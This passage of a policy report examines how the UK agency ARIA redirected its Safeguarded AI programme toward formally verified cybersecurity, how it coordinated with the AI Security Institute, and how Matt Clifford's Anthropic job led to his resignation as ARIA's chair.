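In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million for the machine-learning work, all of it to a single non-profit based in the UK. The organisation would work in a secure environment to protect its models and ideas from theft. ARIA would not give the grant directly to a university or a for-profit company, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

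ARIA asked them to explain how they would work with other relevant British organisations, and gave AISI as an example. This was a more definite plan for contact with AISI than anything in Ammann's statement the following month, but the new non-profit would have had to build the relationship itself. ARIA could have asked this without a shared member, because anyone designing a secure AI laboratory in Britain would have thought of the government's AI testing institute.

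The non-profit was never set up. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the teams. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, when they called him. ARIA now describes the area as cancelled in "a strategic pivot".

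Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same in its tests. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills ARIA was about to spend £18 million developing, so a separate team was much less worth funding.

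This explanation is convincing, since Dalrymple had enough information to make the decision without AISI. METR's results were public, and he could see for himself how good the new models were. He may also have heard things at AISI that he could not repeat in an interview, because he was advising it at the time and it tests the same models.

Dalrymple also does not mention Bengio, the programme's scientific director, although he recalls who proposed stopping and who approved it. He was giving an interview for ARIA's website, not a full history, and may have consulted Bengio earlier. He does not mention Clifford either, but a chair would not normally take part in a decision about one area of one programme.

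ARIA says in the May 2026 thesis that it moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools. That was more than the Alignment Project had at its launch, and AISI was choosing among more than 800 applications that same autumn. In public, each body treated its budget as its own. If the two had been planning their spending together, they might have considered transferring some of the £18 million to the Alignment Project. They may have done so privately and decided against it, since ARIA had good uses for the money in its own programme.

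In the thesis, ARIA gave a second reason for changing direction. It had originally hoped to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but it now thought countries were less likely to agree on this in time. ARIA cites no source for this judgement, so the thesis does not show whether a shared member influenced it. Bengio and Clifford both had a good idea of what governments would accept, since Bengio had dealt with the nominees of 30 governments while chairing the safety report and Clifford had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit. But people who had only followed the summits in the news could have reached the same judgement.

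### The turn to cybersecurity

The applications area changed next, in early 2026, when ARIA made cybersecurity its main subject. ARIA had planned to demonstrate its methods in settings such as energy grids and supply chains, where a computer's mistakes have physical effects. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. ARIA let existing projects of this kind finish but dropped the next round of funding for them.

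ARIA again pointed to the pace of AI. The original plan assumed that companies might keep their most dangerous models off the open market, which would have given customers a reason to want a safer route to the same abilities through a gatekeeper. ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. If attackers could already use powerful models, protecting the software they would attack was more urgent.

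The AI Security Institute (AISI) was studying a closely related question, how the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, compare with those of the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that recent open models did about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is useful evidence on how long dangerous abilities stay out of general reach, but ARIA did not cite AISI's work when it explained the change. AISI may have published the comparison after ARIA had decided.

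ARIA relied on other sources in its later documents. Its May 2026 thesis cited METR and the research group Epoch AI on the speed of progress, and none of the 17 works it recommended for further reading came from AISI. Ammann, by then programme director, wrote about the threat to software in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters. Her main evidence came from Anthropic, whose models had reportedly found thousands of security flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security checks.

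Her argument for formal verification was partly about the effort required. Finding and repairing flaws one at a time helps defenders, but attackers can use the same AI to look for the flaws that remain. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, provided that the specification is right. But proofs used to be extremely slow to write. Specialists needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

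AI could make this much faster, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small program can check the finished proof. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary language models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. ARIA used the same figures in May 2026 when it invited proposals for the new cybersecurity work. These are sound reasons for the change, and ARIA could find all of them in published research.

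Kathleen Fisher is more likely than Bengio or Clifford to help explain the choice of cybersecurity, if any one person does. Before she became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, she had led a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that built formally verified flight-control software, some of it for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. In the November interview, after Fisher had been chosen but before she started, Dalrymple mentioned her programme and suggested a formally verified firewall as Safeguarded AI's first demonstration. ARIA cited her DARPA programme again as a precedent in both the thesis and the call for proposals.

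The growing threat from AI might have led ARIA to cybersecurity under any chief executive. But if her appointment did matter, Clifford may have influenced Safeguarded AI most by choosing her, which he could have done as ARIA's chair without any involvement in AISI.

ARIA offered £20 million in the new call. Three to six teams would build secure software and prove that it worked as specified. Each eight-week cycle would include six weeks of building, a week in which a separate "red team" tried to break in, and a week of review. ARIA eventually chose eight projects, at a total cost of £22 million. It files them under TA2, the same label as the machine-learning plan it cancelled, but they do not revive that plan. They brought ARIA's funding for its new priorities to £40 million of the programme's £59 million, including the £18 million it had already moved.

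The eight projects include work on containing AI agents, which brings Safeguarded AI close to AISI's interests again. The Alignment Project also funds research on controlling AI systems that may try to do harm. Because their subjects overlap, the two public funders would benefit from comparing project lists, if only to avoid paying for the same work twice. Their programme managers could do that by telephone, which would leave no public record.

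### Agreements, staff and testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, and its published agreement with Australia provides for staff exchanges. Australia's institute later joined the Alignment Project. AISI and ARIA do not appear to have published a similar agreement with each other.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. A government institute needs a written agreement with a foreign state or a private company because neither answers to the same ministers. But AISI and ARIA belonged to the same department until July 2026, and officials from that department attended ARIA's board meetings. The two bodies could have lent each other staff or exchanged draft plans much less formally. An agreement would be more useful now that they belong to different departments.

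AISI and Safeguarded AI have also announced no secondments between them and published no joint research paper, and AISI is not known to have tested any tool that Safeguarded AI paid for. The red team for the cybersecurity projects was an obvious opportunity for joint work, since AISI's staff test the hacking abilities of AI models, but ARIA advertised for an outside contractor, with a budget of £2 million to £3 million. ARIA may have had practical reasons, since the contractor had to follow several teams at once for more than a year and AISI might not have been able to spare the people.

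ARIA named neither AISI nor the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main adviser on cybersecurity, in the body of the call. It did promise successful applicants access to a network of unnamed contacts in cybersecurity and among critical infrastructure operators. The Centre could easily be among them, because few organisations in Britain know more about attacks on power grids and water systems. This would be useful coordination, and arranging it would not have required Clifford or Bengio.

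Experts from outside ARIA assessed the cybersecurity proposals, and experts also assessed applications to the Alignment Project, but neither funder named them in its call or guidance. Some experts may have reviewed for both, and someone from AISI may have reviewed proposals for ARIA, or the other way round. A reviewer who saw both sets of applications would have known more about the two bodies' plans than an adviser who attended an occasional meeting, but would not have appeared on any published list of appointments.

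## What officials, participants and critics have said about the overlaps

When Ian Hogarth announced the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, he said in the Taskforce's first progress report that Clifford's place on it "demonstrates the level of coordination" between UK efforts. Hogarth worked inside government and may have seen coordination that left no public record. He also had a reason to advertise it, because he was using the same report to recruit researchers and partner organisations.

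An appointment shows that somebody intended to coordinate, but not that they succeeded. Hogarth had only just formed the board, and he gave no example of Clifford's other posts changing a plan. He mentioned that Clifford chaired ARIA, but he described only the Taskforce and the summit as coordinated. ARIA had little research to coordinate at that point. Gur later told MPs that its first programme directors were in place only from August 2023.

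Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended, that the Taskforce had presented its early findings at the summit's roundtables and that these had driven the discussions. Clifford, who appeared with him, described one demonstration in which a language model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the person asking was working class. The summit's organisers were therefore coordinating with the Taskforce by using its research. But DSIT housed the Taskforce and employed the officials preparing the summit, so the two groups had little need for Clifford to connect them.

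Mian also gave the clearest example of what a shared member's seat had led to. He said the advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio", whom the government then asked to chair the safety report. Clifford said officials wanted Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and would commit to finishing the report before the next summit, six months away. They may have learned this through the board.

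If so, Bengio's seat on the board affected the report by helping the government choose who would chair it. However, Mian was answering an MP who doubted that the new institute could find enough experts, so he had a reason to make the board sound useful. Bengio was also famous enough that officials could have thought of him anyway. Clifford called persuading a Turing Award winner an achievement, which suggests that the government valued Bengio's reputation as well as his work.

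### The critics' charges and the replies

Two days before the summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which gave a very different account of the same people. The account came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, which also published a longer briefing with links to its evidence. Because the article and the briefing are versions of the same investigation, their agreement does not make the charges any more certain.

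The Citizens argued that the summit was focusing on possible catastrophes because of ties to technology companies and to effective altruism. They thought it should have dealt with harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. Their evidence about individuals was mostly factual, but they often phrased their conclusions as questions.

| Person | What The Citizens documented | What they suggested |
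|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First; Clifford chaired ARIA, an idea of Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings | He was "deep in Google money", and his connections may have helped him get the post |
| Yoshua Bengio | Google had given his institute, Mila, $10 million since 2016; he advised ServiceNow, a software company that worked for British public bodies | These ties may have played a part in his appointment |
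| Paul Christiano | He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a partner of the Taskforce | His links to OpenAI and effective altruism may have helped him |
| David Krueger, a researcher working with the Taskforce | Funders linked to effective altruism had given him about $2.3 million | The government preferred researchers with one outlook on AI |

The phrase about Google money goes beyond the evidence. The Citizens had found investments by the co-founders of DeepMind, not by Google, which owns it. Clifford still had an interest to declare, since an investor in his firm ran a company the summit's organisers were dealing with. DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked how its conflict of interest policy worked in practice. The department published Clifford's declaration a year later. This showed that it had a system for managing his interests, but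 was little help to anyone judging the summit at the time.

Another possible reply is that advisers controlled no budget. This addresses the suggestion that public money was going to private businesses, and neither publication identified a Taskforce payment to a company in which an adviser had a stake. It does not address Clifford's work on the summit, where influence mattered more than money. The way the organisers chose which AI companies to invite is a better defence of that work. Clifford told MPs that they began with seven companies that had already made safety commitments to the White House, then added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's company. Google was one of the seven, so it would probably have been invited regardless of who had invested in Entrepreneur First.

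Clifford also rejected the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. He said the summit's approach put the burden of safety testing on a few very large companies and spared small ones. But earlier in the same hearing he had acknowledged that the companies' agreement to allow tests was not binding and that in theory they could abandon it the next day. The companies therefore kept a good deal of control over whether they were tested.

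The link to Cummings adds little, because he left government in 2020, two years before Clifford became ARIA's chair, and The Citizens gave no evidence that he had any say in the appointment. The Citizens used Clifford's post at ARIA only to make this link. They did not ask whether the head of a research agency should be advising another public body with similar interests.

The charge about Christiano is more serious because the Taskforce's progress report supports it. In it, Hogarth named Christiano as an adviser and announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the model-testing arm of the organisation Christiano had co-founded. Hogarth had good reason to want ARC Evals' help, since it had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests for dangerous abilities. But he did not say whether Christiano had recused himself from the decision.

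The government mainly defended its choice of advisers by saying that it lacked expertise. Mian told the MPs that it had to bring in people from universities and industry. This explains the choice of Bengio well, but it is less convincing for Clifford, whose posts required experience of investment and negotiation more than rare technical knowledge.

Good candidates may also have been easier to find than the government feared. Mian said officials had been pleasantly surprised by the quality of the researchers they recruited. When ARIA advertised for a new chief executive in 2025, it received 330 applications, and Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had never seen a stronger field. The role of vice-chair of an advisory board is different, but an open competition might have produced someone who did not already hold two related posts.

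The board's membership is good evidence against the claim that effective altruists dominated it. Of its first seven members, three were senior national security officials, and one was a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The Citizens examined only Bengio, Christiano and Clifford, since Krueger was not on the board. But people from different professions may still overlook the same issues, and Hogarth did not describe any of the seven as a specialist in discrimination or competition, two of the subjects the critics thought the government was neglecting. He did look for some of that knowledge elsewhere, as two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, were to join the Taskforce on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society.

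Inferring people's opinions from their funding is also risky. Neil Lawrence holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him saying there was a "very serious danger of regulatory capture" by big technology companies. Google's grants to Mila are therefore weak evidence of what Bengio would advise. Krueger's grants show that certain funders liked his work, but he may have held the same views before they funded it.

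The government's treatment of its other advisers was better evidence that its circle was narrowing. Lawrence had served on the AI Council, an expert panel that no longer existed by September 2023. In November, Mian confirmed that the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, no longer existed either. He thought this was because its members' terms had ended. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, replied that it was normal to replace people. With fewer panels to consult, ministers may have relied more on advisers they already knew.

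Clark's committee did not pursue the personal charges. None of its members asked Clifford about his investors, although he mentioned his shareholders twice when Dawn Butler MP asked whether he would work for AISI. He said he was going back to the private sector but would support the Institute in whatever way it asked. Nobody pointed out that he was already on its advisory board. The Taskforce had announced the appointment, but an MP who had missed the announcement would have thought Clifford's official connection with AI safety was ending.

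The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee addressed the general problem in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). According to the technology law society SCL (2024), the committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and thought the government took too narrow a view of AI safety. Computer Weekly reported that the committee also questioned how openly the government appointed expert advisers and warned of perceived conflicts of interest.

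The government replied that people joining AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*. This lets officials keep a researcher away from work on a former employer's model. The rule may not apply to the advisory board, and it doesn't let outsiders check whether officials have acted on the declarations.

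### What ARIA's leaders told Parliament

In November 2024 Lord Borwick asked Clifford whether advising the Secretary of State confused his independence as chair of ARIA (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Clifford replied that he would like to think his unpaid work for DSIT had been "an asset for ARIA". He said it had deepened his relationships with officials and politicians, and he hoped this gave him the credibility to argue for ARIA's budget at the next spending review.

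Clifford was describing shared credibility more than coordination. He said his government work had given ARIA a better hearing, but did not claim that it had changed ARIA's research or brought it useful information. He explained why closeness was useful but did not address the part of Lord Borwick's question about independence. Other organisations competing for DSIT's money might have been less pleased that ARIA's chair was also advising the minister.

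By September 2025 ARIA had a budget of £1 billion over five years, according to Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the Commons committee. ARIA had support from both main parties, so the budget does not show that Clifford's relationships had helped. Clifford also told the Lords that having the Government Chief Scientific Adviser on ARIA's board was useful, and that it probably helped that the new science minister, Lord Vallance, had been a founding member of the board. In each case he was talking about support and contacts within government.

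Clifford's evidence also casts doubt on some of the dates in DSIT's register:

- He told MPs in November 2023 that his last day working on the summit would be 10 November, not 2 November.
- In November 2024 he said he was "currently" chairing the work on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, ten weeks after his appointment had officially ended.
- By 3 September 2025 he had left his job as the Prime Minister's adviser, four months ahead of schedule.

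The first difference is minor, but the second suggests that he was still working on the government's AI strategy while preparing ARIA's case for more money.

Neither AISI nor Safeguarded AI came up in the Lords hearing. When a member asked how ARIA got on with other research funders, Gur gave the example of its programme on climate tipping points. The programme's directors consulted the research councils, realised that some of the infrastructure they needed already existed, and formed partnerships with the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory instead of building it again. Gur did not mention a shared member, and the directors seem to have coordinated with the other bodies by consulting them.

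Baroness Brown (2025), who chaired the Lords committee, sent a letter with follow-up questions in January, and Clifford and Gur (2025) wrote back in February.

At the Commons hearing in September 2025, Clifford praised AISI's staff of more than 80 machine-learning researchers as the most remarkable concentration of such talent in any Western government. When Allison Gardner, an MP, asked whether Britain could lead in checking that AI systems are trustworthy, he said he hoped AISI would attract people to related work. Gur then described Safeguarded AI, giving the example of a project by the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca that aimed to let AI control drug manufacturing that companies could not yet safely automate.

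ARIA's chair and chief executive had just talked about the two bodies one after the other, but neither man said that the bodies worked together, and nobody asked. Neither mentioned the Alignment Project, which AISI had launched with ARIA's backing only five weeks earlier. Witnesses mostly answer the questions they are asked, and the MPs had to cover everything from plant biology to the regional spread of ARIA's grants. Even so, the project would have been an obvious example to give in reply to Gardner. Joint work with AISI was probably not among the things either man thought most important about ARIA.

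Gur said that he and ARIA's finance chief met a senior official at DSIT, the department that housed AISI, every month or two, and that ARIA's chief of staff spoke to a DSIT team about how its findings could be useful elsewhere in government. Clifford said that ARIA usually went through DSIT to reach other departments. These officials were another possible source of news about AISI.

Clifford also repeated his statement to the Lords that ARIA's board did not get involved in individual programmes or projects. He had reason to emphasise this, since Parliament had wanted ARIA's experts to take risks without a committee overruling them. But his account fits ARIA's published procedure for choosing projects.

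Onwurah asked about ARIA's senior advisers, who included the head of Google DeepMind. Gur answered that ARIA had recruited them to show its ambition to researchers in many fields. He said they gave some helpful advice but had no role in governing the agency and received no confidential information from it. He called them "signals to talent and communities", which closely matches the idea of shared credibility.

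His description shows that ARIA was willing to appoint eminent people largely for their names, though it does not necessarily apply to Bengio, whom ARIA had appointed to advise a single programme on its science. It also reduces any concern about Hassabis, who was advising ARIA after investing in its chair's company, because an adviser without confidential information or authority had little chance to profit from the role.

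The MPs also asked about ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law. Onwurah pointed out that DARPA, the American agency that inspired ARIA, is subject to such a law. Clifford replied that ARIA was one of the most transparent organisations of its type and published everything on its website. Two months earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that the government had no plans to end the exemption, according to Hansard (2025).

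ARIA publishes a great deal about its research, but Clifford exaggerated when he said "everything". For example, ARIA has not disclosed what it contributed to the Alignment Project, which makes testimony about its dealings with AISI more important.

Kit Malthouse, another MP on the committee, asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur said that ARIA had a thorough conflict-of-interest policy for people in post but was still writing the rules for those who left, and hoped to take them to the board in about four weeks. Under the planned rules, directors would have to notify ARIA and recuse themselves as soon as they began talking to a possible employer. None of the MPs asked what would happen if the chair took another job.

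## Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic and his resignation from ARIA

On 2 September 2026, almost exactly a year after that hearing, it became public that Clifford was joining Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, as managing director of international affairs. According to The Stack, he would lead its work with governments outside North America, in a policy team of 70. Chemistry World described the post as full-time. He planned to remain ARIA's chair, but four days later he decided to resign.

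The dispute was about whether Clifford could hold a public post at ARIA and a private one at Anthropic. It forced ministers to explain how they had judged this, which they had not had to do for his posts at two of the UK's AI safety bodies, ARIA and AISI. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

### How the department handled the news

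Officials at BIST, ARIA's new sponsoring department, learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take the job, as McDonald later told Onwurah's committee. The government had announced the department ten days earlier, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026). The officials used the code of conduct for board members of public bodies to assess whether they could control any real or apparent conflicts of interest well enough for him to stay. They decided they could, and in August the interim permanent secretary agreed a set of safeguards.

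McDonald did not say how the officials found out, or when Clifford began talking to Anthropic. Under the standard Gur had described to MPs for programme directors, Clifford should have recused himself as soon as he began talking to the company about a job. He may have told ARIA and stood aside before 31 July, but there is no public record of it.

Ministers could also have replaced Clifford when his first term ended. He said that he completed his first full term in August, so his second, which the government had approved in 2025, apparently began around the time officials were agreeing the safeguards. McDonald did not say whether anyone considered replacing him then.

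### The resignation and the letters

Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two days after the job became public. She called Clifford's plan to keep both roles a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage through recusal.

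Clifford decided on 6 September to step down and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement.

The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out. He insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since criticism can persuade someone to leave without anyone asking them to.

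A second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, became involved on the day of the announcement, when its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Reynolds. In the letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked six questions, including when Clifford had told the Secretary of State, what criteria officials had applied and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look. He also asked the government to publish its assessment, and complained that BIST had not told his committee about the resignation directly.

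McDonald answered Onwurah on 18 September, the deadline she had set. He gave the dates and listed the safeguards, but described the assessment in only a few lines and did not publish it. He did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. His letter answered some of Byrne's questions, but the government does not seem to have published a reply to Byrne, who had asked for one by 11 September.

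### How the safeguards changed

The interim permanent secretary agreed a longer set of safeguards for Clifford's last two months at ARIA. McDonald described the August set only in outline, so it may have contained more than the table shows.

| Subject | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Clifford stays out of those that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | He stays out of discussions and decisions that could shape the AI sector in ways that give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly |
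| Information | He does not use what he learns at ARIA to help Anthropic | The same; ARIA must also avoid sharing sensitive information about AI or Anthropic inappropriately |
| Partnerships | No ban mentioned | ARIA agrees none with Anthropic, and he sees no papers on possible ones |
| Publicity | No rule mentioned | He does not use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile |
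| Anthropic's public positions | No rule mentioned | He considers whether they conflict with his duties at ARIA and raises any concerns |
| Checks | The department keeps the safeguards under review | ARIA also reports to the department every fortnight, and its chief executive briefs the board |

The September rules were stricter in most respects and made the arrangement easier to check. Under the August rules, as McDonald described them, the department depended heavily on Clifford and ARIA to notice a problem. The fortnightly reports gave the department a regular reason to ask about problems. They also created records at BIST that the public could request, which it could not do with ARIA's own records.

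The wording on decisions is harder to compare. The September rule covered both discussions and decisions, including those affecting the whole AI sector. But it applied only where the benefit to Anthropic was "disproportionate", a word missing from McDonald's summary of the August rule. Under the September rule, Clifford could have taken part in a decision that helped every AI company equally.

The ban on partnerships restricted ARIA more than it restricted Clifford. For about seven weeks after McDonald's letter, ARIA, which has a large interest in AI, could not agree a partnership with Anthropic, a leading AI company, however good the proposal, because of its chair's other job. This was tolerable during a short handover. If Clifford had stayed until 2030, the ban might have prevented useful research, which is a good argument for choosing a new chair instead of designing stronger safeguards.

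### Anthropic's defence and the limits of recusal

Recusal works well when people can recognise the affected decisions in advance. If ARIA had to choose between Anthropic and a competitor as a supplier, for example, Clifford could leave the meeting and let his colleagues decide.

Anthropic argued that his role at ARIA involved few such decisions. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, the company said on 2 September that he would recuse himself from anything involving Anthropic, and that ARIA's executives decided on procurement and programme spending. The company told the news site Sifted that he had not taken part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it or been able to see them. ARIA's executives had handled these discussions behind an "ethical wall", which restricts who can see certain information, with help from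 outside lawyers.

This defence is convincing for individual purchases and projects, and it matches what Clifford told Parliament before the dispute. Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, also suggests in its statement that the executives approved whole programmes such as Safeguarded AI. ARIA's annual report had left that unclear.

But the defence leaves out the decisions a chair does make, such as the choice of chief executive. An ethical wall could keep information from Clifford, but ARIA's executives knew where their chair worked. One of them might have been easier on Anthropic in a negotiation even if Clifford said nothing. The outside lawyers made this less likely, and there is no evidence that it happened.

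The commercial discussions were a real possibility because ARIA was already buying from the company that employed its chair. It held a commercial licence with Anthropic and had other AI suppliers, according to a Sifted report summarised by The Next Web. The licence's value and purpose are not public, so it might have been a minor purchase of software for staff. McDonald does not mention the licence in his letter, and it is unclear whether renewing it would have counted as a partnership under the September rules.

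ARIA and Anthropic had also backed AISI's Alignment Project since July 2025, a year before officials heard about Clifford's job at Anthropic. There is no evidence that he arranged their support.

Recusal becomes much harder when a company has an interest in a large part of an agency's work. Onwurah pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds is about AI or uses it. Suppose the board had discussed whether to expand Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity work, where language models could write both the software and the proofs that it is correct. Anthropic and its competitors all sell such models. Nobody at the meeting could have known whether Anthropic would gain more than the others, because that would depend on which models the research teams later chose.

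If Clifford had stayed on as ARIA's chair while working for Anthropic, he could have left every discussion that might affect AI companies. The board would then have lacked its chair for some of its discussions of AI research. He would still have had other work, because ARIA also funds subjects such as neurotechnology and climate science, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the board's business he would have missed. If he had left only when the board discussed Anthropic, he would have taken part in other decisions that mattered to his employer.

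The government made a similar distinction when the former prime minister Rishi Sunak went to work for Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from the committee that then advised on such moves, says the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic rather than the whole sector. That is a sensible test for a prime minister who has left office, since almost any policy affects some company he might later join. It is less reassuring when somebody still in a public post helps to decide policy for the sector, because he already knows which company is paying him.

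### Information and a cooling-off period

Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI, objected in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) that leaving a meeting would not make Clifford forget what he had learned at earlier ones. ARIA's chair could see confidential information about the finances and plans of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, including a biotechnology company for a reported $400 million.

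The biotechnology purchase is a good reason to doubt that rules about AI were enough. A board paper on a company developing new drugs might not mention AI but could still help a buyer decide what to offer. The September rules formally covered this case, because they barred Clifford from using any information from ARIA for Anthropic's benefit. But the department would have found it very hard to check whether he had followed them, since a person can act on what they remember without leaving a record.

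Darling also cited an investigation by the news organisation Democracy for Sale, which found that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to American technology companies and venture capital groups. The figure is relevant to a wider argument about whom ARIA should fund, but it has little bearing on Clifford's conflict because it covers decisions made before he took the job and does not show that any of the money went to Anthropic.

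Darling wanted a compulsory cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to working for the companies concerned. It would have made little difference to Clifford unless it covered his post at ARIA. He had stopped advising the Prime Minister by 3 September 2025, so a one-year ban starting then would have ended, or had a day left, when his new job became public. A ban starting when he left ARIA would have prevented the overlap, but it might also have discouraged people in the technology industry from chairing ARIA, which wants its leaders to know about business.

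### Did Clifford still have a role at AISI?

A seat on AISI's advisory board would have created a more serious conflict of interest than Clifford's role at ARIA did, because AISI tests Anthropic's models and may find faults in them. He probably no longer sat on the board when he took the Anthropic job. AISI had changed its website sometime in the second half of 2026 to list Jade Leung as vice-chair in his place, and Onwurah described him in her letter only as ARIA's chair and a former adviser to the Prime Minister.

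Byrne does not seem to have thought of Clifford as connected with AISI either. On the day he asked Reynolds about the resignation, he also wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, complaining that his committee had been trying to arrange a meeting with the Institute since July (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The letter did not mention Clifford. McDonald didn't mention an AISI role, but his silence is weaker evidence because his department was no longer responsible for the Institute. It is unclear whether Clifford was still on the board in early 2026, when he may have been talking to Anthropic.

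His earlier service could still be useful to the company, because he knew AISI's leaders and was now responsible for Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, including Britain's. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued in the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position in later arguments. AISI is particularly vulnerable to this because companies give it their models voluntarily.

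Anthropic's dealings with the government also went beyond testing. In February 2025, as the Institute changed its name, the government signed an agreement with the company on using AI in public services, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). Clifford had become the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser the month before. The dates alone don't show that he helped to arrange the agreement, let alone that he was already considering his move there more than a year later.

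### Anthropic's models and the AISI tests

In April 2026, AISI published its tests of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Clifford's job became public the next day.

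The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). But some people in Britain feared that the United States would soon be the only country reviewing the most advanced models (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

American policy explains the change better than Clifford's appointment. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy cannot be the whole explanation, because at about the same time AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Anthropic had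 particular reason to be careful, because the US government had already restricted foreign access to its models in June, before British officials knew about Clifford's job.

In October, the US government dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for this. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain relied on other countries' technology (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

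Clifford was both ARIA's chair and an Anthropic executive when the White House's request became public and when it was withdrawn. His dual role did not protect AISI's access in September. He may have argued for the Institute inside the company, but none of these reports mentions him playing any part in the decisions.

### After Clifford left ARIA

By early December, nearly a month after the transition was due to end, the government had apparently not named a successor. McDonald had also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen BIST's conflict-of-interest rules. No result seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the department would now treat a similar case differently.

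Nothing at AISI or Safeguarded AI is known to have changed because Clifford left. Safeguarded AI's turn to cybersecurity and the pause in the Alignment Project came before he resigned. There is no evidence linking Nora Ammann's absence from the programme's team list to his departure.

It is too early to learn much from Clifford's resignation from ARIA. The board holds only four regular meetings a year, so by early December it may not yet have held one without him. If his link with AISI's advisory board had already ended, his resignation also came too late to show what effect that link had.
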